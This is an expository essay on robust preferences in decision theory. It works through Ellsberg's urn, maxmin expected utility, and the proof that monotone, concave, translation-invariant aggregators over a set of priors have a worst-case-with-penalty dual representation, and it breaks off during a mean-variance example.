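# Dual representations of robust preferences: from an aggregator over a set of priors to a worst case with a penalty

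## Choosing with several priors: acts, scenario sets and aggregators

Decision theory studies choice among options whose results depend on facts the chooser does not know. In its standard model, the chooser has a single probability distribution over those facts. In models of robust preferences, the chooser has several candidate distributions, trusts none of them fully, and values each option cautiously in light of them all. Economists built such models to describe people who avoid unknown odds, and mathematicians in finance built closely related ones to measure the risk of a portfolio. In both fields, a cautious way of combining several evaluations can often also be described as a worst case in which some distributions count for more than others. In convex analysis, the mathematics of convex sets and functions, the two descriptions are called dual.

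### Expected utility with one prior

A state is a full description of whatever matters to the outcome, such as the colour of the ball that comes out of an urn. An act X is an option whose outcome depends on the state: a bet, an insurance policy, a medical treatment. A utility function u turns outcomes into numbers, so u(X) is a number in each state. A prior is one probability distribution over states. Under a prior P, the expected utility of X is

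E_P[u(X)] = Σ_s P(s) u(X(s)),

that is, the utility in each state times the probability of that state, summed over states. An expected-utility maximiser picks the act for which this sum is highest.

The probabilities may be purely personal rather than drawn from dice or actuarial tables. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage laid down axioms on preferences between acts and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them behaves as if maximising expected utility under some prior. His theorem is the main support for the Bayesian view that all uncertainty can and should be expressed as probabilities. But it leaves a practical gap, which Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) illustrate in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* with a couple who want to know their risk of heart disease. John and Lisa are 70, smoke, and have the same cholesterol and blood pressure readings. In May 2010 five online calculators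 put John's ten-year risk at 25, 27, 25, 53 and 50 per cent, and Lisa's at 11, 21, 11, 27 and 27 per cent. The axioms require the couple to have a prior but don't determine which one. To average the five figures, they would have to decide how much weight to give each calculator.

### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that no single prior can reproduce. They challenge the view that a sensible person acts on one prior, even if the right one is hard to find. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn, and a winning bet pays $100. People first choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, then between a bet on red-or-yellow and a bet on black-or-yellow. Most prefer red in the first pair and black-or-yellow in the second, the two bets with known probabilities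 of winning (one third and two thirds).

If winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, the expected utility of a bet is its probability of winning. A preference for red over black then requires P(red) > P(black). A preference for black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which reduces to P(black) > P(red). No prior satisfies both inequalities. Risk aversion cannot explain the preferences either, because with only two outcomes the curvature of u has no effect. The preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two acts should not depend on what they pay in states where they pay the same. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets pay $100 instead of $0 on yellow.

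Ellsberg proposed the urn as a thought experiment, and laboratory experiments have largely confirmed the choices he predicted. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) surveys these experiments, whose subjects include actuaries, executives and trade union leaders as well as students. In one series, MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the known share of red balls from 20 to 50 per cent and found the contradictory pair of choices most often at 33 per cent. The effect is much smaller, but still present, when subjects price each bet separately instead of comparing two side by side. It can also reverse when the known chance of winning is small, say one in ten, with some people preferring an unknown chance that might be larger. Dislike of unknown odds is therefore common but far from universal, and the models that follow describe the people who have it.

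### Scenario sets, profiles and aggregators

Someone facing the urn does know a good deal: the chance of red is 1/3, and the chance of black lies somewhere between 0 and 2/3. It is natural to keep several priors in play. A scenario set is the set of alternative priors, written P_θ, with the index θ running over a set Θ. (In finance a "scenario" is often a single state, such as a market crash. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021), in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty*, use the word for a whole probability distribution, and that is its meaning here.) Each act then has one expected utility per prior. The function that lists them is the act's expectation profile:

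m_X(θ) = E_θ[u(X)].

An aggregator Φ turns the profile into one number, and the value of the act is V(X) = Φ(m_X).

This two-step procedure assumes that only an act's profile matters. In the urn, a bet on red and a sure outcome of utility 1/3 both have expected utility 1/3 under every prior, so every aggregator values them equally. Any dislike of known risks must therefore be included in u, and Φ deals only with disagreement among the priors. The assumption follows from a condition that Fadina and colleagues call scenario monotonicity. Restated for acts instead of financial losses, it requires that if X does at least as well as Y under every prior in the set, then X is worth at least as much overall. Two acts with the same profile each do at least as well as the other under every prior, so they must have the same value.

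We can compare aggregators using a simplified version of the urn in which the chooser considers just two compositions. Black has probability 1/6 in one (15 black balls and 45 yellow) and 1/2 in the other (45 black and 15 yellow). A winning bet is still worth 1.

| Bet | Under 1/6 black | Under 1/2 black | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
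| Yellow | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Red-or-yellow | 5/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Black-or-yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The average makes the chooser indifferent within each of Ellsberg's pairs. The minimum reproduces his pattern, ranking red above black (1/3 to 1/6) and black-or-yellow above red-or-yellow (2/3 to 1/2). Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed this rule, which ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors, to explain Ellsberg's choices. They suggest that a person with too little information to form one prior treats a set of priors as possible and, being averse to uncertainty, judges each act by the least favourable prior in the set.

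The two compositions in the table are just a convenient example. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that the minimum yields Ellsberg's pattern for any set of priors that fixes red at 1/3 and lets black range from below 1/3 to above it. If the set contains every composition the urn allows, the bet on black is worth 0, as though the urn held no black balls, and the bet on red or yellow is worth only 1/3, the same as the bet on red alone. A narrower set avoids these extreme values.

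Unequal weights on the two compositions do not help the average. Weights are a probability distribution μ over the scenario set, and they differ in kind from a prior, which is a distribution over states. They do produce a prior, however. The mixture of priors with weights μ is

P_μ = Σ_θ μ(θ) P_θ,

and the weighted average of an act's profile equals its expected utility under that mixture:

Σ_θ μ(θ) m_X(θ) = E_{P_μ}[u(X)].

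Both sides add up the same products μ(θ) P_θ(s) u(X(s)) in a different order. A chooser who averages with fixed weights therefore maximises expected utility with the single prior P_μ, so Ellsberg's argument applies. In the example, let w be the weight on the first composition. Black is worth 1/2 − w/3, which is below the 1/3 for red only if w exceeds 1/2. Red-or-yellow is worth 1/2 + w/3, which is below the 2/3 for black-or-yellow only if w is less than 1/2.

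A defender of the single prior can reply that w should be 1/2, since nothing the chooser knows favours black over yellow, and that the resulting indifference is the reasonable attitude. Gilboa and Marinacci give a version of this argument for an urn with two colours and grant that it is tempting. But they also call the elegance of such experiments misleading, because the information about the colours is perfectly symmetric. John has no comparable symmetry he could use to decide how much weight to give each of his five calculators.

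Averages and minima also respond differently to an extra scenario. If we add a third composition in which all sixty unknown balls are black, the profile of the bet on black becomes (1/6, 1/2, 2/3). Its equal-weight average rises from 1/3 to 4/9, but its minimum stays at 1/6, because enlarging the set can never raise a minimum. Fadina and colleagues treat the corresponding property of risk measures as a form of aversion to uncertainty, but they note a practical objection to it. A risk manager who learns of another plausible model under which a position is safe may reasonably want to lower the assessed risk.

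### Concavity and hedging

The minimum in the table differs from the average in how it treats blends. The bets on black and on yellow have profiles (1/6, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/6), and averaging these entry by entry gives (1/3, 1/3). Each bet does badly under one composition and well under the other, while the blend does equally well under both. The minimum is 1/6 for each bet and 1/3 for the blend, whereas the average is 1/3 for all three.

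An aggregator is concave if a blend of two profiles is always worth at least the corresponding blend of their values. In symbols, for any profiles m and n and any λ between 0 and 1,

Φ(λm + (1−λ)n) ≥ λΦ(m) + (1−λ)Φ(n).

The two sides are equal for a weighted average. For the minimum, the left side can be larger, because the prior that is worst for m need not be worst for n, so in a blend one act's higher value under a prior can offset the other's lower value. Concavity expresses a taste for hedging, here against having the wrong prior. The maximum over priors expresses the opposite taste, since it gives black and yellow a value of 1/2 each but their blend only 1/3.

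Mixing two bets does not always provide a hedge. A half-and-half mixture of the bet on black and the bet on red, whose profile is flat, has the profile (1/4, 5/12). Its minimum is 1/4, exactly halfway between the separate values of 1/6 and 1/3. A flat profile contributes the same amount to every entry of the mixture, so it does not offset the low entry of the other bet.

Concavity also rules out preferring an unknown chance of winning to a known chance of 1/10 in the following case. Suppose an urn holds balls of ten colours in unknown proportions, and the chooser values a bet on each colour equally. An equal blend of the ten bets wins with probability exactly 1/10, whatever the urn contains. A concave aggregator values this blend at least as highly as any single bet, so it cannot rank a bet on one colour above the known chance.

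### Acts that yield lotteries

The blends so far are arithmetic on profiles, and a theory of choice needs them to be things a person could choose. Splitting the stake will not do: $50 on black and $50 on yellow is a real bet, but for most people the utility of $50 is not half the utility of $100. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann supplied a better device in 1963. In their setting the outcome of an act in each state is a lottery with known probabilities, and the utility of a lottery is its expected utility. The mixture λX + (1−λ)Y is the act that yields, in each state, the lottery of X with probability λ and the lottery of Y otherwise. Its utility in every state is then λu(X) + (1−λ)u(Y), and taking expectations under each prior gives

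m_{λX+(1−λ)Y} = λm_X + (1−λ)m_Y.

Mixing acts mixes their profiles, so an observer could check the inequality that defines concavity by looking at choices. For instance, the half-and-half mixture of the bets on black and yellow pays nothing if the ball is red and gives an even chance of the prize if it is black or yellow.

Gilboa and Schmeidler state their axioms in this setting, which also shows that a taste for hedging conflicts with independence, the counterpart here of Savage's sure-thing principle. Independence says that if X is better than Y, then mixing each with the same third act, in the same proportion, should leave the order unchanged. Howard Raiffa used the idea against Ellsberg in 1961. Someone who prefers red to black, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, should presumably prefer a coin toss between the two favoured bets to a coin toss between the two rejected ones. But the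 two tosses are equivalent, because each gives an even chance of $100 whatever colour is drawn.

In the running example, both tosses have the profile (1/2, 1/2), so every aggregator makes the chooser indifferent between them. Under the minimum, the favoured bets are worth 1/3 and 2/3, and their mixture is worth 1/2, halfway between them. The rejected bets are worth 1/6 and 1/2, but their mixture is also worth 1/2, above the halfway value of 1/3. The mixture gains value because the bets on black and on red-or-yellow hedge each other perfectly. With his "presumably", Raiffa assumes that mixing adds no such benefit. Gilboa and Schmeidler reject full independence because mixing can hedge, and keep it only for mixtures with constant acts, which yield the same lottery in every state and so hedge nothing.

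Raiffa's coin argument still has some force. A person who may bet on either black or yellow can toss a coin to pick the colour, which gives a known 1/3 chance of winning. John cannot do the same with his risk of heart disease, because he does not get to choose which outcome to bet on.

### A cautious rule described in two ways

The minimum is the most cautious aggregator that never values an act below its worst expected utility. Ellsberg favoured a milder rule. He thought that many people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, without expecting it to happen. His rule gives the best estimate a degree of confidence ρ between 0 and 1, and values an act at ρ times its expected utility under that estimate plus (1 − ρ) times its minimum expected utility over the set. In the example, with equal weights as the best estimate and ρ = 1/2, red is worth 1/3, black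 1/4, red-or-yellow 7/12 and black-or-yellow 2/3. These values produce Ellsberg's pattern, as do the values for every other ρ below 1.

A plain worst case over a smaller set of priors gives the same four values as the blend of an average and a minimum. The weight w on the first composition ranges from 1/4 to 3/4, and each bet is worth its lowest expected utility over the resulting mixtures. Black has expected utility 1/2 − w/3, which is lowest at w = 3/4, where it equals 1/4. Red-or-yellow has expected utility 1/2 + w/3, which is lowest at w = 1/4, where it equals 7/12. The values of the other two bets do not depend on w.

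Ellsberg's rule can be rewritten in this way because it is concave and has two further properties. It is monotone, meaning that raising an entry of a profile never lowers the value, and it is translation-invariant, meaning that adding a constant k to every entry adds k to the value. For a finite scenario set, any aggregator with these three properties values an act at the lowest sum, over all weights μ, of expected utility under the mixture P_μ and a penalty α(μ), which may be infinite and does not depend on the act:

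V(X) = min_μ { E_{P_μ}[u(X)] + α(μ) }.

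## How the variational formula is derived

An aggregator with these three properties determines its penalty, which a single calculation recovers. Let g be a bounded profile, meaning its entries g(θ) all lie between two finite limits. The notation ∫g dμ means the average of g under weights μ, which for a finite scenario set is the sum Σ_θ μ(θ) g(θ). The supremum (sup) of a set of numbers is its least upper bound, and the infimum (inf) is its greatest lower bound. They replace the maximum and the minimum when no member of the set reaches the bound.

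### The theorem

Suppose that Φ gives every bounded profile a finite value and is monotone, concave and translation-invariant. Then, for every g,

Φ(g) = min_μ { ∫g dμ + α(μ) }, with α(μ) = sup_g { Φ(g) − ∫g dμ }.

The value of an act is therefore

V(X) = min_Q { E_Q[u(X)] + c(Q) }, with c(Q) = inf { α(μ) : P_μ = Q }.

The formula for Φ minimizes over weights on the scenario set, while the formula for V minimizes over single priors Q. The penalty c(Q) is infinite if Q is not a mixture of priors in the scenario set.

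Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, proved a theorem of this kind for financial positions, whose payoffs depend on the state. The entries of a profile depend on the prior instead, but the proof works for functions on any index set. Righi (2018), in *A theory for combinations of risk measures*, applies the theorem to aggregators in this way, replacing states with the objects to be combined and probabilities of states with weights over those objects. The signs are reversed in finance. A risk measure is high when a position is bad, so it is convex instead of concave, and it equals a maximum of expected loss minus a penalty.

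### Proof for finitely many priors

With n priors, a profile is a list of n numbers. The proof finds, for each profile g, weights that attain the minimum there.

Concavity supplies a tangent plane. A supergradient of Φ at g is a list p of n slopes such that, for every profile h,

Φ(h) ≤ Φ(g) + Σ_θ p(θ) (h(θ) − g(θ)).

As a function of h, the right side equals Φ at g and lies on or above Φ everywhere else. A finite concave function on lists of n numbers has a supergradient at every point. The points on or below the graph of Φ form a convex set with (g, Φ(g)) on its boundary, so by the supporting hyperplane theorem there is a flat surface through that point with the whole set on one side. The surface cannot be vertical, because Φ has a value at every profile and so its graph has points on both sides of any vertical surface. The surface is therefore the graph of a function with constant slopes,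 and these slopes are p.

Monotonicity makes the slopes non-negative. Let h equal g except that its entry for one prior θ is larger by 1. Then Φ(h) ≥ Φ(g), while the tangent plane gives Φ(h) ≤ Φ(g) + p(θ). Hence p(θ) ≥ 0.

The slopes p(θ) sum to 1 because Φ is translation invariant. Let h be g with a constant k added to every entry. Then Φ(h) = Φ(g) + k, and the tangent plane gives k ≤ k Σ_θ p(θ). Setting k = 1 shows that the sum is at least 1, and setting k = −1 shows that it is at most 1.

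The slopes are therefore weights, and we can call them μ. Rearranging the inequality for the tangent plane gives

Φ(h) − ∫h dμ ≤ Φ(g) − ∫g dμ for every h.

The left side is the quantity whose supremum defines α(μ), and it is largest at h = g. So α(μ) = Φ(g) − ∫g dμ, which rearranges to Φ(g) = ∫g dμ + α(μ). For any other weights ν, the definition of the penalty gives α(ν) ≥ Φ(g) − ∫g dν, so ∫g dν + α(ν) ≥ Φ(g). Therefore Φ(g) is the minimum of ∫g dν + α(ν) over all weights ν, attained at ν = μ, which proves the formula for Φ.

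The plain minimum over the two urn compositions is an example. The bet on black has the profile (1/6, 1/2), and near this profile the minimum equals the first entry. Its slopes there are (1, 0), so all the weight is on the composition with few black balls. The bet on red has the flat profile (1/3, 1/3), where the graph has a kink, and every pair (w, 1 − w) with w between 0 and 1 is a supergradient.

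The weights that attain the minimum at a profile are exactly the supergradients there. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues showed this for functions on states in *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (2014). They interpret the minimising priors at an act X as the beliefs that rationalise the chooser's preferences at X, meaning that any act strictly preferred to X has a higher expected utility than X under each of them. These beliefs vary with the act. Under the plain minimum, the chance of black is 1/6 in the minimising prior for a bet on black and 1/2 in the minimising prior for a bet on yellow, so no single prior can account for all the choices.

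### What the penalty measures

The penalty α(μ) is, by definition, the largest amount, over all profiles g, by which the aggregator's value Φ(g) exceeds the average ∫g dμ. If the penalty on μ were any lower, the sum of ∫g dμ and the penalty would be less than Φ(g) for some profile g, and the formula would undervalue that profile.

This makes α the minimal penalty. If another penalty β yields the same aggregator, then Φ(g) ≤ ∫g dμ + β(μ) for every g and μ. Subtracting the integral and taking the supremum over g gives α(μ) ≤ β(μ). Convex conjugation, with signs adapted to concave functions, turns Φ into α. Föllmer and Knispel's *Convex Risk Measures* uses the operation's other common name, the Fenchel–Legendre transform.

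The usual normalization is Φ(0) = 0, which by translation invariance makes a constant profile k worth k. The lowest penalty is then 0. Weights μ have zero penalty if the chooser never values any profile above its average under μ.

Ellsberg's blend of an average and a minimum gives a quick check of the conjugation formula. Take ρ = 1/2, with equal weights on the two compositions as the best estimate. Write the entries of a profile as m + s and m − s, so that m is their average and |s| is half the gap between them. The minimum is m − |s|, and the blend is worth m − |s|/2. Under weights (w, 1 − w) the profile averages m + (2w − 1)s. The term m cancels, leaving

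α(w) = sup_s { −|s|/2 − (2w − 1)s }.

For a given size of s, the expression equals (|2w − 1| − 1/2)|s| when the sign of s is chosen to make it as large as possible. If w lies between 1/4 and 3/4, the bracket is zero or negative, so the supremum is 0. For any other w, the expression grows without limit as |s| increases, so the penalty is infinite. This excludes every w outside the range from 1/4 to 3/4, the same range over which Ellsberg's rule takes a plain worst case.

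Föllmer and Schied's field has another way to describe the same quantity. A regulator calls a financial position acceptable if it needs no extra capital, and the counterpart here is a profile with a value of at least 0. Translation invariance allows us to subtract Φ(g) from every entry of g, which leaves a profile worth exactly 0 without changing the gap between its value and its average. Therefore

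α(μ) = sup { −∫h dμ : Φ(h) ≥ 0 }.

In Föllmer and Knispel's terms, the minimal penalty on a distribution is the largest expected loss that any acceptable position has under that distribution. A distribution therefore receives a high penalty if a position the regulator already accepts has a large expected loss under it.

### Every penalty defines an aggregator

The theorem has a converse. Choose any function β that assigns a number or infinity to each μ, is bounded below, and is finite for at least one μ. Then define

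Φ(g) = inf_μ { ∫g dμ + β(μ) }.

The conditions on β keep Φ finite. For each fixed μ, raising an entry of g never lowers the sum in braces, and adding k to every entry adds k to it. The infimum inherits both properties, so Φ is monotone and translation-invariant. For concavity, take two profiles g and h and a number λ between 0 and 1. For every μ,

∫(λg + (1−λ)h) dμ + β(μ) = λ(∫g dμ + β(μ)) + (1−λ)(∫h dμ + β(μ)) ≥ λΦ(g) + (1−λ)Φ(h).

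The infimum of the left side over μ is Φ(λg + (1−λ)h), which is therefore at least λΦ(g) + (1−λ)Φ(h).

A modeller can thus write down almost any penalty and get a cautious aggregator. But different penalties can define the same aggregator. Suppose β is 0 when all the weight is on either of the two urn compositions and infinite otherwise. The resulting Φ is the minimum, and its minimal penalty is 0 for all weights, because no weighted average of two numbers is below the smaller one. The minimal penalty is always convex, since it is a supremum of functions that are linear in μ plus a constant. The β in this example is not convex, and conjugation replaces the infinite values between its two zeros with 0.

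### From weights to a single prior

The average of an act's profile under weights μ is its expected utility under the mixture P_μ, so the formula for Φ makes V(X) the minimum over μ of E_{P_μ}[u(X)] + α(μ). The expected utility depends on μ only through P_μ, so if several sets of weights produce the same prior Q, only the lowest of their penalties, c(Q), can affect the minimum. We can therefore minimise first over the weights that produce a given Q and then over Q, which proves the formula for V. With finitely many priors, the weights μ that attain the minimum for Φ produce a prior P_μ that attains the minimum for V.

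In the urn with two compositions, each mixture comes from just one pair of weights. If we add a third composition with 30 black and 30 yellow balls, which is an equal mixture of the other two, different weights can produce the same mixture. Let Φ be the plain average of the three entries. Equal weights then have a penalty of 0, and all other weights have an infinite penalty. Equal weights produce a prior with a 1/3 chance of black, and so does putting all the weight on the new composition. The penalty on this prior is the lower of these two penalties, which is 0.

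The penalty c is convex. Take priors Q₁ and Q₂ with finite penalties, and choose weights μ₁ and μ₂ that produce them at penalties within some small ε of c(Q₁) and c(Q₂). The blend λμ₁ + (1−λ)μ₂ produces the prior λQ₁ + (1−λ)Q₂. Since α is convex, the penalty on the blended weights is at most λα(μ₁) + (1−λ)α(μ₂), so

c(λQ₁ + (1−λ)Q₂) ≤ λc(Q₁) + (1−λ)c(Q₂) + ε.

This holds for every positive ε, and so also without it.

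The mixtures P_μ of a finite scenario set make up its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all its priors. The penalty c is infinite outside the hull. With the two urn compositions, the hull consists of the priors with a 1/3 chance of red and a chance of black between 1/6 and 1/2, so a prior with a 0.6 chance of black never affects the minimum, whatever the aggregator. Inside the hull, c may be finite or infinite. If the aggregator is an average with fixed weights, c is 0 at one mixture and infinite at all the others, and the formula for V reduces to expected utility.

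Righi proves a more general version, in which the items combined are convex risk measures, each with its own penalty, instead of expectations. The combined penalty on Q then consists of the penalty on the weights μ and the lowest average penalty, under μ, over all ways of assigning a distribution to each risk measure so that the assigned distributions mix to Q. An expectation under P_θ corresponds to a penalty of 0 on P_θ and infinity on every other distribution. With expectations, the second part is therefore 0 if P_μ = Q and infinite otherwise, which leaves c(Q).

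If the scenario set is finite and utilities can take any real value, c is also the minimal penalty for V. *Robust risk measures* (Righi and Targino, 2026) studies a similar infimum over mixtures, which arises when one averages a risk measure over payoffs near the one in question. Such an infimum is always convex, and it equals the minimal penalty exactly when it is lower semicontinuous, meaning that it never jumps upward in the limit of a sequence. For a finite scenario set, c is lower semicontinuous because α is lower semicontinuous and the weights form a closed and bounded set.

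### Infinitely many priors

A chooser may want to allow every share of black balls between 0 and 2/3, and the scenario set is then infinite. On an infinite-dimensional space, a concave function need not be continuous, and the argument from supporting surfaces can fail. Here monotonicity and translation invariance supply the continuity. Let d be the supremum of |g(θ) − h(θ)| over all θ, which is the distance between g and h in the supremum norm. Every entry of g is at most d above the corresponding entry of h, so Φ(g) ≤ Φ(h + d) = Φ(h) + d. Exchanging g and h gives the same bound in the other direction. Hence

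|Φ(g) − Φ(h)| ≤ d.

In other words, Φ is Lipschitz continuous: if no entry changes by more than d, the value changes by no more than d.

The next step uses the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, under which a suitably continuous convex function equals the conjugate of its conjugate. Applied to a continuous concave Φ, the theorem gives

Φ(g) = inf_ℓ { ℓ(g) + α(ℓ) }, with α(ℓ) = sup_h { Φ(h) − ℓ(h) },

where ℓ runs over all continuous linear functions from profiles to numbers. Most of these have an infinite penalty and drop out. Suppose ℓ(h) is negative for some profile h with no negative entries. Multiply h by a large number t. By monotonicity Φ(th) is at least Φ(0), while −ℓ(th) grows without limit, so α(ℓ) is infinite. Suppose instead that ℓ gives the constant profile 1 a value other than 1. For a constant profile k, translation invariance gives

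Φ(k) − ℓ(k) = Φ(0) + k(1 − ℓ(1)),

and a suitable choice of k makes this as large as we like. The functions ℓ that remain are averages. They give non-negative values to non-negative profiles and the value k to the constant k.

Each of them is an integral against weights on Θ, but these weights may be only finitely additive. The weights of finitely many disjoint sets of priors add up to the weight of their union, but this can fail for an infinite sequence of disjoint sets. For example, an even spread over the whole numbers gives each number weight zero but the whole set weight one. A further continuity condition on Φ excludes such weights. Föllmer and Knispel obtain an optimum that is attained, not just a bound, because the finitely additive probabilities form a compact set in a suitable topology. *Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations* (Ball, 2024) derives the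 corresponding result for preferences from the Hahn–Banach theorem without any topology on acts.

The mixture of priors is now P_μ(A) = ∫P_θ(A) dμ for each event A. If the weights are countably additive and the integrals are well defined, P_μ is an ordinary probability distribution and expected utility under it equals the average of the profile, as Righi verifies. If the weights are only finitely additive, P_μ may also be only finitely additive.

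The penalty c can still be finite only on the closed convex hull of the priors, which contains their mixtures and the limits of those mixtures. If Q lies outside this set, a separation theorem gives a bounded function f of the state with E_Q[f] < inf_θ E_θ[f]. An average of the values E_θ[f] cannot be below their infimum, so no weights on the priors produce Q, and c(Q) is infinite.

### An urn with a tolerance of 0.1

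A penalty can take values other than 0 and infinity. Consider, for the urn with two compositions, the aggregator

Φ(g) = min { average, minimum + 0.1 }.

This function is the smaller of two quantities, the average of the two entries and the lower entry plus 0.1. Both are monotone, concave and translation-invariant, so their minimum is too. A chooser who uses it goes by the average unless the lower entry is more than 0.1 below it.

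As before, write the entries as m + s for the composition with a 1/6 chance of black and m − s for the composition with a 1/2 chance. The value is m if |s| is at most 0.1, and m − |s| + 0.1 otherwise. Let w be the weight on the composition with a 1/6 chance. With the larger choice of sign, the expression in the definition of the penalty is

|2w − 1||s| − max{0, |s| − 0.1}.

It does not fall as |s| increases to 0.1, and it does not rise after that, because |2w − 1| is at most 1. The supremum is therefore at |s| = 0.1, and

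α(w) = 0.1|2w − 1| = 0.2|w − 1/2|.

The mixture with weight w has a chance of black q = 1/2 − w/3. Solving for w gives w − 1/2 = 1 − 3q, so

c(q) = 0.2|1 − 3q| for q between 1/6 and 1/2.

The prior that gives each colour a 1/3 chance has penalty 0, and the penalty rises linearly to 0.1 at either end of the range. Every other prior has an infinite penalty.

A bet on black that pays 1 is worth the minimum of q + 0.2|1 − 3q|. This equals 0.2 + 0.4q for q below 1/3 and 1.6q − 0.2 for q above 1/3. Both expressions increase with q, so the minimum is at the smallest allowed value, q = 1/6. The expected utility there is 0.167 and the penalty is 0.1. Their sum is 0.267, which matches the value computed directly from the aggregator.

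| Bet | Average | Minimum + 0.1 | Value | Minimising q | Penalty at that q | Value if winning is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.333 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Black | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 1/6 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Yellow | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Red-or-yellow | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Black-or-yellow | 0.667 | 0.767 | 0.667 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.20 |

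When winning is worth 1, the chooser shows Ellsberg's pattern. In the last column, a winning bet has a utility of only 0.3. An experimenter could arrange this by giving winners a lottery ticket with a 0.3 chance of the $100 prize. The profile of the bet on black is then (0.05, 0.15). Its average is 0.10 and its minimum plus 0.1 is 0.15, so the bet is worth 0.10, the same as the bet on red, and the chooser no longer shows an aversion to unknown odds.

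No maxmin rule with a fixed set of priors can reproduce this change, because under such a rule multiplying all utilities by 0.3 multiplies every value by 0.3. If red is strictly better than black at the higher stakes, it is also strictly better at the lower ones. A maxmin rule can fit the values at either level of stakes alone, so only a comparison across stakes can distinguish the two models. When winning is worth 1, the set of priors with a 1/3 chance of red and a chance of black between 4/15 and 2/5 gives all five values in the table. When winning is worth 0.3, a single prior with equal chances gives all five.

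The dual formula accounts for the change. If winning gives utility k, the value of the bet on black is the minimum of kq + 0.2|1 − 3q|. Lowering q from 1/3 reduces the expected utility at the rate k and increases the penalty at the rate 0.6. When k is below 0.6, the penalty rises faster than the expected utility falls, so the minimum stays at q = 1/3. When k is above 0.6, the minimum moves to q = 1/6, and the value is k/6 + 0.1. A maxmin rule would give the bet the same value at those stakes if the lowest chance of black among its priors were 1/6 + 0.1/k. This chance falls from 1/3 at k = 0.6 to 4/15 at k = 1 and approaches 1/6 as the stakes grow. The threshold of 0.6 depends on the unit of utility, because the tolerance of 0.1 is an amount of utility. Doubling u leaves the choices unchanged only if the tolerance and the penalty also double.

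### What choices reveal about the penalty

The theorem assumes that Φ has a value for every bounded profile, however large its entries. But if there is a best and a worst prize, the available acts generate only a limited set D of profiles. *Niveloids and their extensions* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) studies when a niveloid, the paper's term for a monotone and translation-invariant function, can be extended from part of the space to all of it while keeping these properties. It compares the problem to checking whether a regulator's decisions are consistent with a proper risk measure when only some of the decisions are known.

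For a convex set D and a concave Φ, the extension works if Φ(h) − Φ(g) ≤ sup_θ (h(θ) − g(θ)) for all g and h in D. We can then give any bounded profile g the value

sup { Φ(h) + k : h in D, k a constant, h + k ≤ g }.

The condition on Φ ensures that the extended function agrees with the original on D. The extended function is monotone, translation-invariant and concave, so the theorem applies to it.

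But the extension and the penalty need not be unique. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove, in their paper on variational preferences, that choices determine a convex, lower semicontinuous penalty uniquely if the range of utilities is unbounded. If the range is bounded, they find a smallest and a largest such penalty, and every convex, lower semicontinuous function between them represents the same preferences. The smallest never exceeds the length of the utility range, so it is finite even for priors outside the convex hull of the scenario set. In the urn, if utilities run from 0 to 1, the prior under which the ball is certainly red has a minimal penalty of 2/3, and replacing this penalty with infinity changes no value.

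The chooser with the tolerance of 0.1 is an extreme case if the best prize has utility 0.3. No profile then has a gap wide enough to exceed the tolerance, so every choice agrees with expected utility under equal chances. For priors in the hull, the smallest penalty that fits these choices is 0.1|1 − 3q|, half the true one. The largest is 0 at q = 1/3 and infinite elsewhere. An observer who saw only these choices could not tell the three penalties apart, but they imply different values for the bet on black when the prize has utility 1: 0.217 under the smallest penalty, 0.267 under the true one and 0.333 under the largest.

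## What each condition on the aggregator does

In the proof for finitely many priors, concavity gave a tangent plane, monotonicity made its slopes non-negative, and translation invariance made them sum to 1. Several familiar aggregators lack one of these properties. They still have dual formulas, but these formulas are not a minimum over probabilities of expected utility plus a penalty.

### Monotonicity

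Since Harry Markowitz's work on portfolios, investors have often valued a portfolio at its mean return minus a multiple of the variance. An aggregator can apply the same rule to a profile by taking its average and subtracting half its variance, where the variance measures how much the priors disagree. In *Alpha as Ambiguity*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino derive a portfolio rule that penalises disagreement in this way, as an approximation to another model of ambiguity.

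With two equally weighted priors, the profile (0, 10) has an average of 5 and a variance of 25. Subtracting half the variance from the average gives it a value of 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, while the profile (0, 0) has a value of 0. The chooser therefore prefers (0, 0), even though (0, 10) is 10 higher under the second prior and equal under the first.

This aggregator is concave and translation-invariant, so it has tangent planes whose slopes sum to 1. If π(θ) is the reference weight on a prior and ḡ is the average of the profile, the slope for that prior is

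π(θ) [1 − (g(θ) − ḡ)].

The slope is negative for any entry more than 1 above the average. At (0, 10) the slopes are 0.5 × 6 = 3 and 0.5 × (−4) = −2. If the two priors are the urn compositions with a 1/6 and a 1/2 chance of black, weighting them by these slopes gives black a "probability" of 3/6 − 2/2 = −1/2.

Conjugation still works if we allow such weights. Write the entries again as m + s and m − s, with weights w and 1 − w. The aggregator equals m − s²/2, and its penalty is

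α(w) = sup_s { −s²/2 − (2w − 1)s } = (2w − 1)²/2.

This is half the chi-square divergence between the weights and equal weights. The divergence is the sum, over priors, of the squared difference in weight divided by the reference weight, where the reference weights are the equal ones. For (0, 10), m = 5 and s = −5, so the dual formula minimises 5 − 5(2w − 1) + (2w − 1)²/2. Over all real numbers w, the minimum is −7.5, at w = 3.

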